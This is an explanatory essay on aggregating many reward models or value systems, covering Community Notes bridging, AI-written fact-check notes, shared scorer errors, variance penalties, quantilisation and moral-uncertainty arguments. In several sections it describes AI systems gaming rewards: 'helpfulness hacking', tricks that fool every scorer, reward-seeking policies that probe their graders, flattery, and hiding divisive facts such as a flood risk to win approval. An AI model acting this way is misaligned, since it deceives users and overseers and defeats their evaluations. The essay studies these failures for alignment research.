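The constant c is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The product f_u · f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining approval goes into i_n, the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that f_u is negative for raters on the left and positive for raters on the right.

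Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and c is 0.3. All 90 in the larger camp rate note A helpful, and all 10 in the smaller camp rate it not helpful. Note B gets a helpful rating from 80% of each camp and a not-helpful rating from the rest. Ignoring some corrections, the algorithm explains the ratings as follows:

| Note | Mean rating | Variance | Slant f_n | Helpfulness i_n |
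|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |

The basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it publishes B and not A. The variance penalty would instead favour A, because A has both the higher mean and the lower variance, and so scores higher on m − λv whatever λ is. The penalty depends only on how much people disagree, whereas bridging also depends on whether the disagreement follows the usual division between camps.

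Li and Bakker explain that the algorithm also pulls every i_n towards zero with a fixed force, which a note can overcome only by collecting enough favourable ratings. This gives some protection against a small panel agreeing by chance, but it also disadvantages notes that arrive late.

A single viewpoint number can't represent every important division. If low-income raters were spread evenly across the political range, a note that harmed them could still have an f_n near zero. Their objections would lower i_n only in proportion to their numbers, much as in an ordinary average.

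The notes that pass appear to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccination were entirely accurate, according to Miller and colleagues, whose work on AI-written notes is described below. But few notes pass. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 reached helpful status, after an average of 26 hours. It also cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them to users.

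Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater rated every note and opinion was not polarised, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it failed to publish more than 40% of them in every condition tested. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

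They then added raters who deliberately marked down notes they thought were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but a large enough group of saboteurs changes those verdicts and so passes the filter. These simulations show that a rule requiring broad agreement gives a dishonest minority an effective way to block approval, though they don't show that anyone has disabled the real system this way.

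### Training models to write notes

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed using Community Notes ratings to train language models, which they called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft note. The system would then calculate i_n from these predictions and use it as the reward. This would be close to training on many value systems combined, with bridging instead of the variance penalty.

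Their paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, and they describe two ways the training could go wrong. A model might learn to write false notes that are persuasive and seem neutral, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also write every note in the same bland, inoffensive style. To counter this, they suggest rewarding some notes for novelty as well as for their predicted score.

Li and Bakker tested how raters respond to AI-written notes by publishing 1,614 of them on X between November 2025 and January 2026, using a system built from prompts and search tools. Only 13.1% reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts. But the AI notes usually appeared later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning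 raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

X also lets volunteers suggest changes to notes drafted by its Grok model, and Grok may then revise them. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The revisions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.

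*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest real system of this kind, the Community Writer, built by the team that runs Community Notes. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok with extra training on what people had previously found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model, uses another model that predicts helpfulness to pick the best, and rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After publishing notes, it deletes those with poor early ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings.

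These figures show that a system built around approval from opposing camps can work at scale. They don't show that its notes are more accurate, because its success is measured by the same ratings that guide it. Some of that success comes from choosing which posts to write about. In the largest stream of candidate posts, a filter keeps only the 17% most likely to receive a helpful note. This reduces the stream's share of the posts on which human writers produced a helpful note from 73% to 56%. Many of the discarded posts may have too few readers to attract ratings, but a system rewarded for agreement can also do better by avoiding subjects on which agreement is hard to reach.

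No published study appears to have trained a policy hard on a penalised aggregate of real people's values. The Community Writer comes closest, but Miller and colleagues don't say how directly the bridging score entered Grok's training, and choosing among three drafts is far weaker optimisation than the best-of-K searches in the ensemble experiments. Meta's chatbot learned from real users' reactions, but Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so the models could never disagree about the same answer during training. A direct test would train one policy on the plain average of a varied group's predicted ratings and another on the penalised average, optimise both harder until the predictions stopped being reliable, and then ask the same people to judge both.

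## What happens when every scorer makes the same mistake?

A disagreement penalty responds only to errors that differ between scorers. If all five scorers overrate an answer by 4 points, its mean score rises by 4 and its variance doesn't change, so m − λv also rises by 4, whatever λ is. The results of the more cautious rules (the lowest score, the low quantiles, CVaR and the soft minimum) also rise by exactly 4.

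### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much error of this kind remains when several reward models or language-model judges score the same answers. In a simple version of their model, scorer i gives an answer the score

s_i = quality + c + u_i

Here c is an error that all the scorers share, and u_i is scorer i's own error. Both average zero over the answers the system would ordinarily produce, and they are independent of each other. When n scores are averaged, the individual errors partly cancel, but c is in every score and survives intact. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

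Var(c) + Var(u)/n

and the expected disagreement, the average value of v, is

Var(u) · (n − 1)/n

The shared error appears in the first formula and not in the second.

Suppose each scorer's total error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of ρ. Then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ. With ten scorers and ρ = 0.5, the mean's error has a variance of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If the ten scorers' errors were independent, the variance would be 0.1. The mean of the ten correlated scorers is therefore only about as accurate as the mean of 1.8 independent ones. Adding more scorers hardly helps, since the variance would still be 0.505 with a hundred scorers and could not fall below 0.5 with any number.

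With ten scorers, the variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement always add up to 1. Any error that doesn't cause disagreement stays in the mean. If two panels have equally accurate members, a developer who plans to average the members' scores should prefer the panel whose members disagree more.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

No other statistic based on the scores alone would detect c either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by constructing two situations with identical scores. They take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero over ordinary answers, then add it to each answer's quality and subtract it from every scorer's error. Each score is quality plus error, so the scores stay the same even though the shared error has changed by h. Any statistic calculated only from the scores is therefore the same in both situations, however many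 scorers and answers there are.

For example, ten scorers might all give long answers an 8 and short answers a 4. The long answers may really be 4 points better, or all the answers may deserve a 6, with the scorers overrating long ones by 2 and underrating short ones by 2. If half the answers are long, the errors average zero and both explanations fit the scores perfectly.

A developer needs either evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about the form the errors take to tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab mention a method called CARE that uses the second approach, modelling the hidden factors that might influence several judges at once. Its results depend on the model's assumptions about those factors being correct.

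### How much a search can gain from it

The same variance limits how far a search can be misled. Suppose best-of-K selection picks the candidate with the highest mean score. Let z be the error in one candidate's mean score, and let V be the variance of z. The argument assumes that the tails of z are no heavier than a normal distribution's, meaning that the average of exp(t·z) is at most exp(t²V/2) for every t > 0.

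1. The largest of K positive numbers can't exceed their sum. The average of exp(t · largest error) is therefore at most K · exp(t²V/2).
2. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tV/2.
3. This limit is tightest at t = √(2 log K / V), where it equals √(2V log K).

The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the candidates, so on average the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2V log K). For ten scorers and 1,000 candidates, the numbers are as follows:

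| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent scorers | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 3.7 |

These figures are upper limits. If the errors are normal and true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by only about 1.4 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 0.3 when they are independent. Afrin and Shihab's limit on lost quality, measured against the best candidate in the search, is twice the limit on overstatement. That makes it 5.5, which is too loose to be useful here because the actual loss would be about 0.6.

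The guarantee also fails if the errors have heavy tails, or if the search reaches answers on which the scorers err more than they did on ordinary ones. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt as they go, but only if the scorers stay equally reliable throughout. They say that without this condition, it doesn't cover a policy that changes in response to its scorers during training.

### Audits of real reward models

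Afrin and Shihab then measured the overlap in real reward models. They used five models from three families. Two small language models wrote the answers, and a reward model from a fourth family served as a proxy for true quality. A panel of four, drawn from all three families, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent scorers.

With 32 candidates per prompt, using four scorers instead of one lowered the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost against the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Each figure comes from a single panel, so the improvement may partly reflect which scorers were in it.

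A second audit used school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. A very small language model, which solved about 3% of the problems per attempt, made 32 attempts at each of 120 test problems and got at least one right for 44 of them. Picking the attempt with the highest plain mean score across five reward models gave a correct answer to 12 problems. Using each attempt's lowest score instead of the mean gave 13, as did an uncertainty penalty and a set of weights designed to reduce overlapping errors. CARE gave 11, and the best single reward model gave 9.

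None of these rules differed reliably from the mean. Five scorers together beat the average single scorer by about 3 percentage points, but they missed at least 31 of the 44 solvable problems under every rule. Shared errors would produce this result, but so would large, separate errors by five weak scorers. The audit covers only one task and one tiny generator.

### Where a penalised search ends up

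Penalising disagreement changes which errors are worth exploiting. Imagine five scorers, λ = 0.5, and a trick that makes each scorer it works on overrate an answer by 5 points. If they would otherwise agree, the trick changes the reward like this:

| Scorers fooled | Rise in mean | Rise in variance | Rise in penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
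| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under the plain mean, fooling four of the five scorers raises the reward nearly as much as fooling all five. With the penalty, it raises the reward less than half as much, and fooling only one or two lowers it. An optimiser with limited room to move away from the reference model will therefore use that room for tricks that work on every scorer.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to make this precise. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study how traits spread in reinforcement learning without being rewarded directly. In the equation's basic form, the change in a trait's average level over a small step is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. In a toy experiment that rewarded only quality, a second trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when negatively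 correlated.

Here the trait is the shared error c. If individual errors are independent of c, its covariance with m − λv is

Var(c) + Cov(c, quality) − λ · Cov(c, v)

When shared errors are unrelated to how much the scorers disagree, the last term is zero and the penalty doesn't change the pressure towards those errors. It then affects the search only by stopping other exploits from raising the reward. But if answers with large shared errors cause less disagreement than usual, Cov(c, v) is negative and the penalty increases the pressure towards shared errors.

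Even in the milder case, a penalty only delays the failure. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools a single scorer, and one in 10,000 contains a trick that fools them all. Either trick raises the mean enough to beat any sound answer, but the penalty cancels the gain from fooling one scorer. The chance that the search picks a trick is then:

| Candidates searched (K) | Plain mean | With the penalty |
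|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The penalty allows a search about ten times as large for the same risk. This may be why it does well in experiments with limited optimisation, even though some exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found got past every ensemble. Low variance at the end of training is weak evidence of safety, because an optimiser also produces low variance when it finds an exploit that every scorer rewards.

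### People can all be wrong together

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue about an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that people who rate an AI system's behaviour make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns their ratings perfectly learns the errors too. One participant gives the example of a theme park, where queues may take up 95% of a visitor's day but only about 30% of their memory of it. Visitors with opposite politics would presumably misremember the day in the same way.

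The participants disagree about how much this matters, and neither offers an experiment. One suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations might specify a concept of happiness that is good enough in every respect people care about. The other thinks an AI system could learn such a concept and still not pursue it, because strong optimisation against ratings would produce a system that aims at the rating process itself. They agree that a reward can be slightly wrong everywhere without disaster, and that the danger is in regions where it is wildly wrong.

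Choosing a panel for its varied values protects against a system that serves one outlook at the expense of the rest, but it gives much less protection against a false belief that everyone on the panel shares. People score an action by what they believe it will do. A utilitarian, a libertarian and a devout Catholic may want very different things from a new medicine, but if the trial data are fabricated and all three believe them, all three will approve it.

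The penalty can even reward deception about contested matters. For example, a road plan might shorten commutes but make floods more likely in one district. Half the panel lives elsewhere and scores the plan 8, while the other half lives in the district and scores it 2. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If the system leaves the flood risk out of its summary, everyone scores the plan 8 and the reward is 8. The omission gains 7.5 points, compared with 3 under the plain mean, because it removes both the objection and the disagreement. This is the case in which Cov(c, v) is negative, and it is probably common, since a system can often gain by hiding the facts that divide people.

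Flattery requires no false claim about the world, only a weakness that most people have, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

### Are many delegates harder to game?

By contrast, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) argue in *Automated Parliaments* that their proposed parliament of AI delegates would be "far more difficult" to game because it considers several frameworks, each independently. Each delegate represents an outlook such as deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. It has one model that writes an answer, one that modifies the other delegates' answers and one that scores the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest total score wins, with each delegate's scores weighted by the credence in its theory.

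This is right for tricks aimed at one delegate, and the limited range of scores helps. With three equally weighted delegates, fooling one can raise an answer's average score by at most a third of a point. An exploit usually has to fool two or three delegates to be worthwhile.

How hard it is to fool all three delegates depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, and 1% of answers fool each delegate, one answer in a million fools all three. A search through 1,000 candidates then has a 0.1% chance of containing one. If the same 1% of answers fool every delegate, the search almost certainly finds one. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest building the scoring models by giving language models a few examples of each theory's judgements. Three copies of one language model given different examples would still process the text in the same way, so a false statement that misled one would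 probably mislead the others.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested how well the parliament scores morally contentious scenarios, and report a loss 57.3% lower than the baseline's. The baseline was a single score requested without examples, so some of the improvement may come from the examples. The test did not involve an AI system trying to game the scores, but the researchers worry that a modifier might do something similar by arguing against its own theory to win marks from the other delegates. For example, a deontologist's model might end up recommending that one person die to save five because compassion is a virtue.

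### More varied scorers

Reducing the correlation between scorers helps more than adding scorers. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the panel from 10 to 20 scorers lowers the variance of the mean's error only from 0.55 to 0.525. Keeping 10 scorers and halving the correlation lowers it to 0.325.

Scorers from different makers may still make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab cite Guneet Kohli's finding that nine leading language-model judges, from seven model families, were together worth about two independent votes. They also cite Elliot Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that the models' errors overlapped substantially. Afrin and Shihab recommend measuring the overlap on answers from the policy that the scorers will judge, instead of inferring it from who made the models.

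Giving scorers different information may do more than giving them different values or architectures. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a false claim that everyone believes, one of ten scorers has now seen the source documents. That scorer gives the answer a 0, and the other nine give it an 8. The mean is 7.2, still above a sound answer that all ten score at 6. The variance is 5.76, so a penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the reward to about 4.3 and the sound answer wins. This correction requires at least one scorer who knows the truth. The penalty would lower the reward just as much if the nine were right and the tenth had been misled.

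### Outside checks of quality

Measuring the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The usual choice is a stronger judge that is not on the panel. If the judge's errors are independent of the panel's and have a variance of τ², comparing the panel with the judge gives an estimate of V + τ² instead of V. The panel's disagreement stays the same, so the judge's errors cannot be distinguished from errors the panel shares. In a simulation where V was 0.625, a judge with an error variance of 1 produced an estimate of 1.626.

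Two anchors can correct this. Subtracting each anchor's score from the panel's mean gives two differences for every answer. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, the two differences share only the panel's error, so their covariance equals V. In the simulation, this covariance was 0.623.

Independence is much harder to get from real judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. An anchor that shares the panel's errors is worse than a noisy one, because the shared errors cancel when the scores are subtracted and the panel appears more accurate than it is.

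Anchors also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on what a search can exploit, calculated from anchor measurements. When they applied it to the mathematics problems using 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

The best anchors are exact checks, such as a known answer to a calculation or a test that a program must pass. Questions of value have no such checks, so exact checks can't catch a moral error that the whole panel shares. They can still cover the facts that people's judgements rest on, such as whether the booking exists or whether the road will flood the district.

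### Asking people where the scorers disagree

Developers can also ask people about the answers on which the scorers disagree. Afrin and Shihab report on a 2022 test of this idea, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles whose members saw different random resamples of the data, then used each ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next. This did no better than choosing at random. The uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to all the members starting from the same language model.

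Afrin and Shihab ran a small trial with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on the prompts with the most disagreement beat training on random prompts by 0.023 points on an outside judge's scale, averaged over three runs. The 95% interval, from −0.023 to 0.069, includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. The labels also came from the ensemble's mean, so they could not have corrected an error that all the scorers shared.

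The decomposition suggests that the method disappoints because disagreement points to answers with large individual errors, which averaging already reduces, while an answer that every scorer overrates never reaches a human. Checking the winners of a search is more promising. In the earlier example with the penalty and 10,000 candidates, 63% of winners exploit the universal trick, so checking five winners has a 99% chance of catching it, compared with 1% for checking 100 randomly chosen ordinary answers. This works only if the checkers don't fall for the trick themselves.

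### Weaker optimisation

If nobody can find the shared errors, developers can limit how strongly the system optimises for high scores. Quantilisation, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of the reference model's answers, has a guarantee that holds whatever the errors are.

Let p(a) be the probability that the reference model gives answer a. The quantiliser drops the answers outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/f, so that their probabilities again sum to one. No answer's probability can therefore exceed p(a)/f. Let H(a) be the harm that answer a does, measured so that it is never negative. Then

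expected harm = Σ (new probability of a) · H(a) ≤ (1/f) · Σ p(a) · H(a)

With f = 1%, the quantiliser does at most 100 times the expected harm of the reference model, even if every scorer gives the harmful answers its highest scores. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 contains the universal trick, at most 1% of the quantiliser's answers will contain it, compared with 63% of the answers chosen by best-of-10,000.

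Caution reduces quality less than one might expect. If quality is normally distributed and ten scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the quantiliser's answers have an expected quality of about 2.1, compared with 2.6 for the best of 1,000. Best-of-K with a small K gives a similar guarantee, since selecting from K draws can make an answer at most K times as likely. Best-of-100 has the same 1% limit and an expected quality of about 2.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such cap. A KL penalty limits only an average, so a policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors while incurring little penalty.

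The guarantee depends on the reference model. If a third of the model's ordinary answers already flatter the user, a limit of 100 times that rate rules nothing out, and the quantiliser may flatter everyone. Quantilising guards against rare exploits, but many human biases are common. An agent that quantilises each of ten steps separately at 1% can also make a harmful sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely, so the selection would have to apply to whole plans. The limit also keeps brilliant answers rare if the reference model would almost never give them.

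### Why varied tasks are different from varied scorers

Some kinds of variety may not make a reward harder to exploit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

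*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In the model, enough training diversity always makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate, though the rarer that reasoning is at the start, the more diversity it takes. To illustrate, if 10,000 training episodes cover 100 kinds of task equally, a habit that exploits one kind can earn reward in only 100 episodes, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000.

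There is some evidence that training can strengthen this tendency, but not that variety is the cause. Apollo Research tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit its rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

Varied environments give a policy different problems, each of which may have a single grader, whereas varied scorers all judge the same answer. A trick then has to satisfy every scorer at once, so narrow tricks get less reward, but a general strategy doesn't necessarily get more. The prediction about varied training is therefore not an argument against a large panel. But if developers assign each scorer to different tasks to save money, the scorers become part of the varied environment, and the policy can get more reward by working out which scorer is judging it.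 Williams and colleagues' chatbot did something like this when it learned which users it could manipulate.

Having every scorer judge every answer avoids that problem, but a disagreement penalty would still work poorly against a reward-seeking policy. Such a policy can reason about its scorers and search deliberately for flaws they would all miss, rather than finding them by chance as an ordinary optimiser does.

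## Should conflict between values count against an action?

The argument for penalising conflict between values has two premises: nobody knows which value system is right, and an outcome that is the best possible by one value system may be terrible by others, especially after an intensive search. The conclusion is that an AI system should prefer actions that are acceptable under every plausible value system, even when another action has a higher average score. Both premises can be challenged, and they are not enough to establish the conclusion.

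### Is there a right answer to be unsure about?

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares moral disagreement with two simpler kinds. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and they need a fair compromise. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. Their tastes may not conflict, since they may want the holiday equally and both want to take it only if it is morally permissible. It is unclear whether an AI system should treat their opinions as evidence, look for a compromise, or apply some moral principle regardless of their opinions. Robinson finds proposals of all three types but little argument for choosing between them.

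A disagreement penalty could be a way of handling evidence about moral truth or a form of compromise, and the two uses call for different panels. A designer who treats the scores as evidence can ignore a view known to be mistaken, but in a compromise everyone affected has a claim to be counted, even if their view is mistaken.

The easier premise to defend is that nobody knows which value system is right. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of the "burdens of judgment", the difficulties of moral thinking that predictably lead intelligent people to disagree even when they reason in good faith.

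### When one system's best outcome is another's disaster

How much value systems conflict depends on what they value and which options exist. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move one square per turn. One possible reward function gives a point for each turn spent in the left square, and another gives a point for each turn spent in the right square. The robot thinks the left-hand function is 50.1% likely to be correct. If it maximises expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever, earning nothing under the right-hand function, which it considers only 0.2 percentage points less likely to be correct.

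Armstrong argues that even a supporter of the right-hand function would have accepted this policy before learning which function was more probable. Moving back and forth through the centre earns each function a point only one turn in four, whereas committing to the more probable function gives each an even chance of earning a point every turn. This argument is weaker for real people, who usually know whether they are in the minority.

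Adding other squares changes the result. If one square is worth 0.7 to the left-hand function and 0.5 to the right-hand one, its average is about 0.6, and the robot settles there even without a penalty on disagreement. If a square is worth 1.5 to the left and −0.1 to the right, its average is about 0.7, so the robot goes there, and the right-hand function scores lower than if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong expects such losses mostly between antagonistic values, such as creating more flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Values that only compete for resources can often both be better satisfied.

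### What the average already takes into account

Even if conflicts of this kind are common, it doesn't follow that a designer should subtract anything from the average, because a weighted average already reflects how bad a terrible outcome is.

Suppose that if Emma and Fred have a duty to give, taking the holiday scores −10 and donating scores 0. If they have no such duty, the holiday scores 0 and donating scores −1. When the duty is 50% likely, the holiday averages −5 and donating averages −0.5, so choosing the action with the higher average already means donating to be safe.

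If the duty has a 5% probability, the holiday averages −0.5 and donating averages −0.95, so the holiday has the higher average. A variance penalty with λ above about 0.1 reverses this, as does raising the probability to just over 9%. If 5% and −10 are the right numbers, the penalty counts the same risk twice, and if they are wrong, the designer can correct them directly.

Doubt about the weights does not by itself justify the penalty. If the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5% and the decision stays the same. The designer needs a reason to think that the weights are wrong in a particular direction. Armstrong's reason is that a learning process that prefers simple explanations will give too little probability to people's real values, which are complicated. He agrees that plain averaging fails in that case, and that the designer must either raise the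 weight of the complicated functions or force the AI to treat the functions more equally.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong generalises the objection. He argues that any good reason for using a minimum over utility functions can be built into a weighted mix of them instead, where the AI can trade it off against other gains. His model includes ordinary goods and possible necessities, and losing a real necessity would make the ordinary goods worthless. Suppose there are ten possible necessities, only one is real, and the AI can't tell which. One plan sacrifices one of the ten and produces 100 units of ordinary goods, while another keeps all ten and produces 50. The risky plan has an expected value of 90, but the worst-case rule scores it at 0 and picks the safe plan. If five of the ten were real, the risky plan's expected value would fall to 50, equal to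 the safe plan's, but the worst-case rule would still score it at 0.

The worst-case rule can also be reckless. Once one candidate necessity is lost, the lowest score is zero, no matter how many ordinary goods there are. The AI would then give up almost all of those goods for a tiny chance of getting the lost candidate back.

A reader of the same essay points out that worst-case reasoning is correct for someone who must drive across ground where an opponent has hidden landmines. The driver can't predict where the mines are but knows that the opponent wants to hit the vehicle, so the driver should plan for the most harmful placement. Nobody chooses the true moral theory in order to cause harm, but an optimiser does select answers for their high scores, so the errors in a winning answer are worse than those in an ordinary one. This is a reason to distrust extreme scores, even for answers that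 every value system rates highly.

### Caution without a penalty

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) argues that an AI will behave cautiously if its designers write down everything they know about their own uncertainty. In his example, a robot loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a flag. Its designers forbid it to run over a baby, so it runs over some vases that they also valued. Because they would always forget some objects if they tried to list them all, they instead tell the robot that people value about one in six kinds of object, at 10 points each. The expected loss from crushing an unknown object is then 1.67 points, which justifies a detour of one turn but not two. If the robot notices that people keep underestimating how many things they care about, it can raise the estimate to one in three, which justifies a three-turn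 detour.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, another of his essays, applies the idea to 1,005 variables. People certainly care about five of them and also about 100 of the others, but the AI doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to spend, and spending 200 on a variable raises it to only about 14, so returns diminish. Some variables are "stiff" and need 40 times as much spending for the same result. The AI's behaviour depends on how the designer defines success:

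- If success is the mean of the five known variables, the AI spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest.
- If success is the mean of all 105 variables that people care about, the AI spends something on everything, but almost nothing on the stiff ones.
- If success is the lowest of those 105 variables, the AI raises the ordinary variables together. Once about 40 are stiff, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the AI has to raise the stiff ones too.

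The last definition produces the caution Armstrong wants. It takes a minimum over the things one set of values requires, not over rival value systems. The AI protects all of these things because losing any important one would be a disaster by people's actual values, not because their values conflict.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) argues that even a little knowledge about a proxy's errors changes the best policy. If the errors are equally likely to go either way at every outcome, they cancel out and the AI should maximise the proxy. If designers know that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel out, and the AI should aim at something else. A reader replies that the AI may then find a different extreme policy to which this knowledge doesn't apply, and Armstrong concedes that one bit of information can't do much.

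Demski's reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), is more sceptical. If each utility function in the mix is not quite right, the mix is not quite right either, and Demski questions whether it would survive strong optimisation. A function's weight sets the rate at which the AI will trade it for others, but does not guarantee it a share of the results. Suppose ten functions have equal weight, and an action raises nine of them by 1 point and lowers the tenth by 8. The average rises by 0.1, so the AI takes the action even if the tenth function is the true one. By Demski's first estimate, a function needs more than half the weight to guarantee that the AI gives it any consideration. A variance penalty would block this action at any λ above about 0.014.

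In the discussion below the essay, Demski imagines an AI that is evenly split between valuing paperclips and valuing staples. It could make objects that serve as both, but these might be bulkier. If it can make 100 paperclips, 100 staples or 40 combined objects, the expected values are 50, 50 and 40, so it gambles on making only one product. A penalty with λ above 0.004 favours the combined objects. Diminishing returns also favour them. If value grows with the square root of the number made, the gamble is worth 5 on average and the combined objects are worth 6.3.

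Armstrong thinks part of the fear of Goodhart effects comes from designers leaving out diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. In his robot example, even slightly diminishing returns make the robot keep visiting both squares. But this solution works only for values that do have diminishing returns. Some utilitarians hold that a second billion happy lives adds as much value as the first, and a designer who builds diminishing returns into these utilitarians' theory has changed it.

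Armstrong gives four conditions under which people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects. The AI must use a weighted mix of reward functions, the mix must include the ideal function without giving it an unfairly low weight, the functions must be on comparable scales, and any diminishing returns must be included. He considers the condition about the ideal function the hardest to ensure. If that condition isn't met, a penalty on disagreement may help somewhat as a crude correction.

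### Levelling down and cruel vetoes

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that if equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it benefits no one. He called this the levelling down objection. The variance penalty can make such a change an improvement overall, as when scores of 1 and 1 beat scores of 2 and 10. Parfit's alternative was to give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit to anyone counts in favour of an action, but counts more the worse off the recipient is. The soft minimum and the concave curves work this way, so a designer can avoid levelling down without returning to the plain average.

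The objection is most serious when scores measure how well people's lives go. When the scores come from moral theories instead, a lower score does not in itself harm anyone. Even then, it makes little sense to choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative.

Cruel views are a harder problem. Suppose 19 of 20 people give 10 to a plan that opens schools to a minority, while the twentieth, who hates that minority, gives it 0. The mean is 9.5 and the variance is 4.75, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is about 7.1. A plan that excludes the minority would get a higher reward if all 20 people gave it 7.5. Under the worst-case rule, the one hateful person could block the better plan.

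Some vetoes are justified, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy it, but copyright holders could reasonably have a veto because the work is theirs. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected and, when disagreement is serious, perhaps putting all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. These proposals depend on who objects and why. But the variance is the same whether a low score comes from someone the plan would hurt or from someone who wants others hurt, so a designer would have to judge the reasons for the objections before calculating the penalty.

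### The pull towards doing nothing

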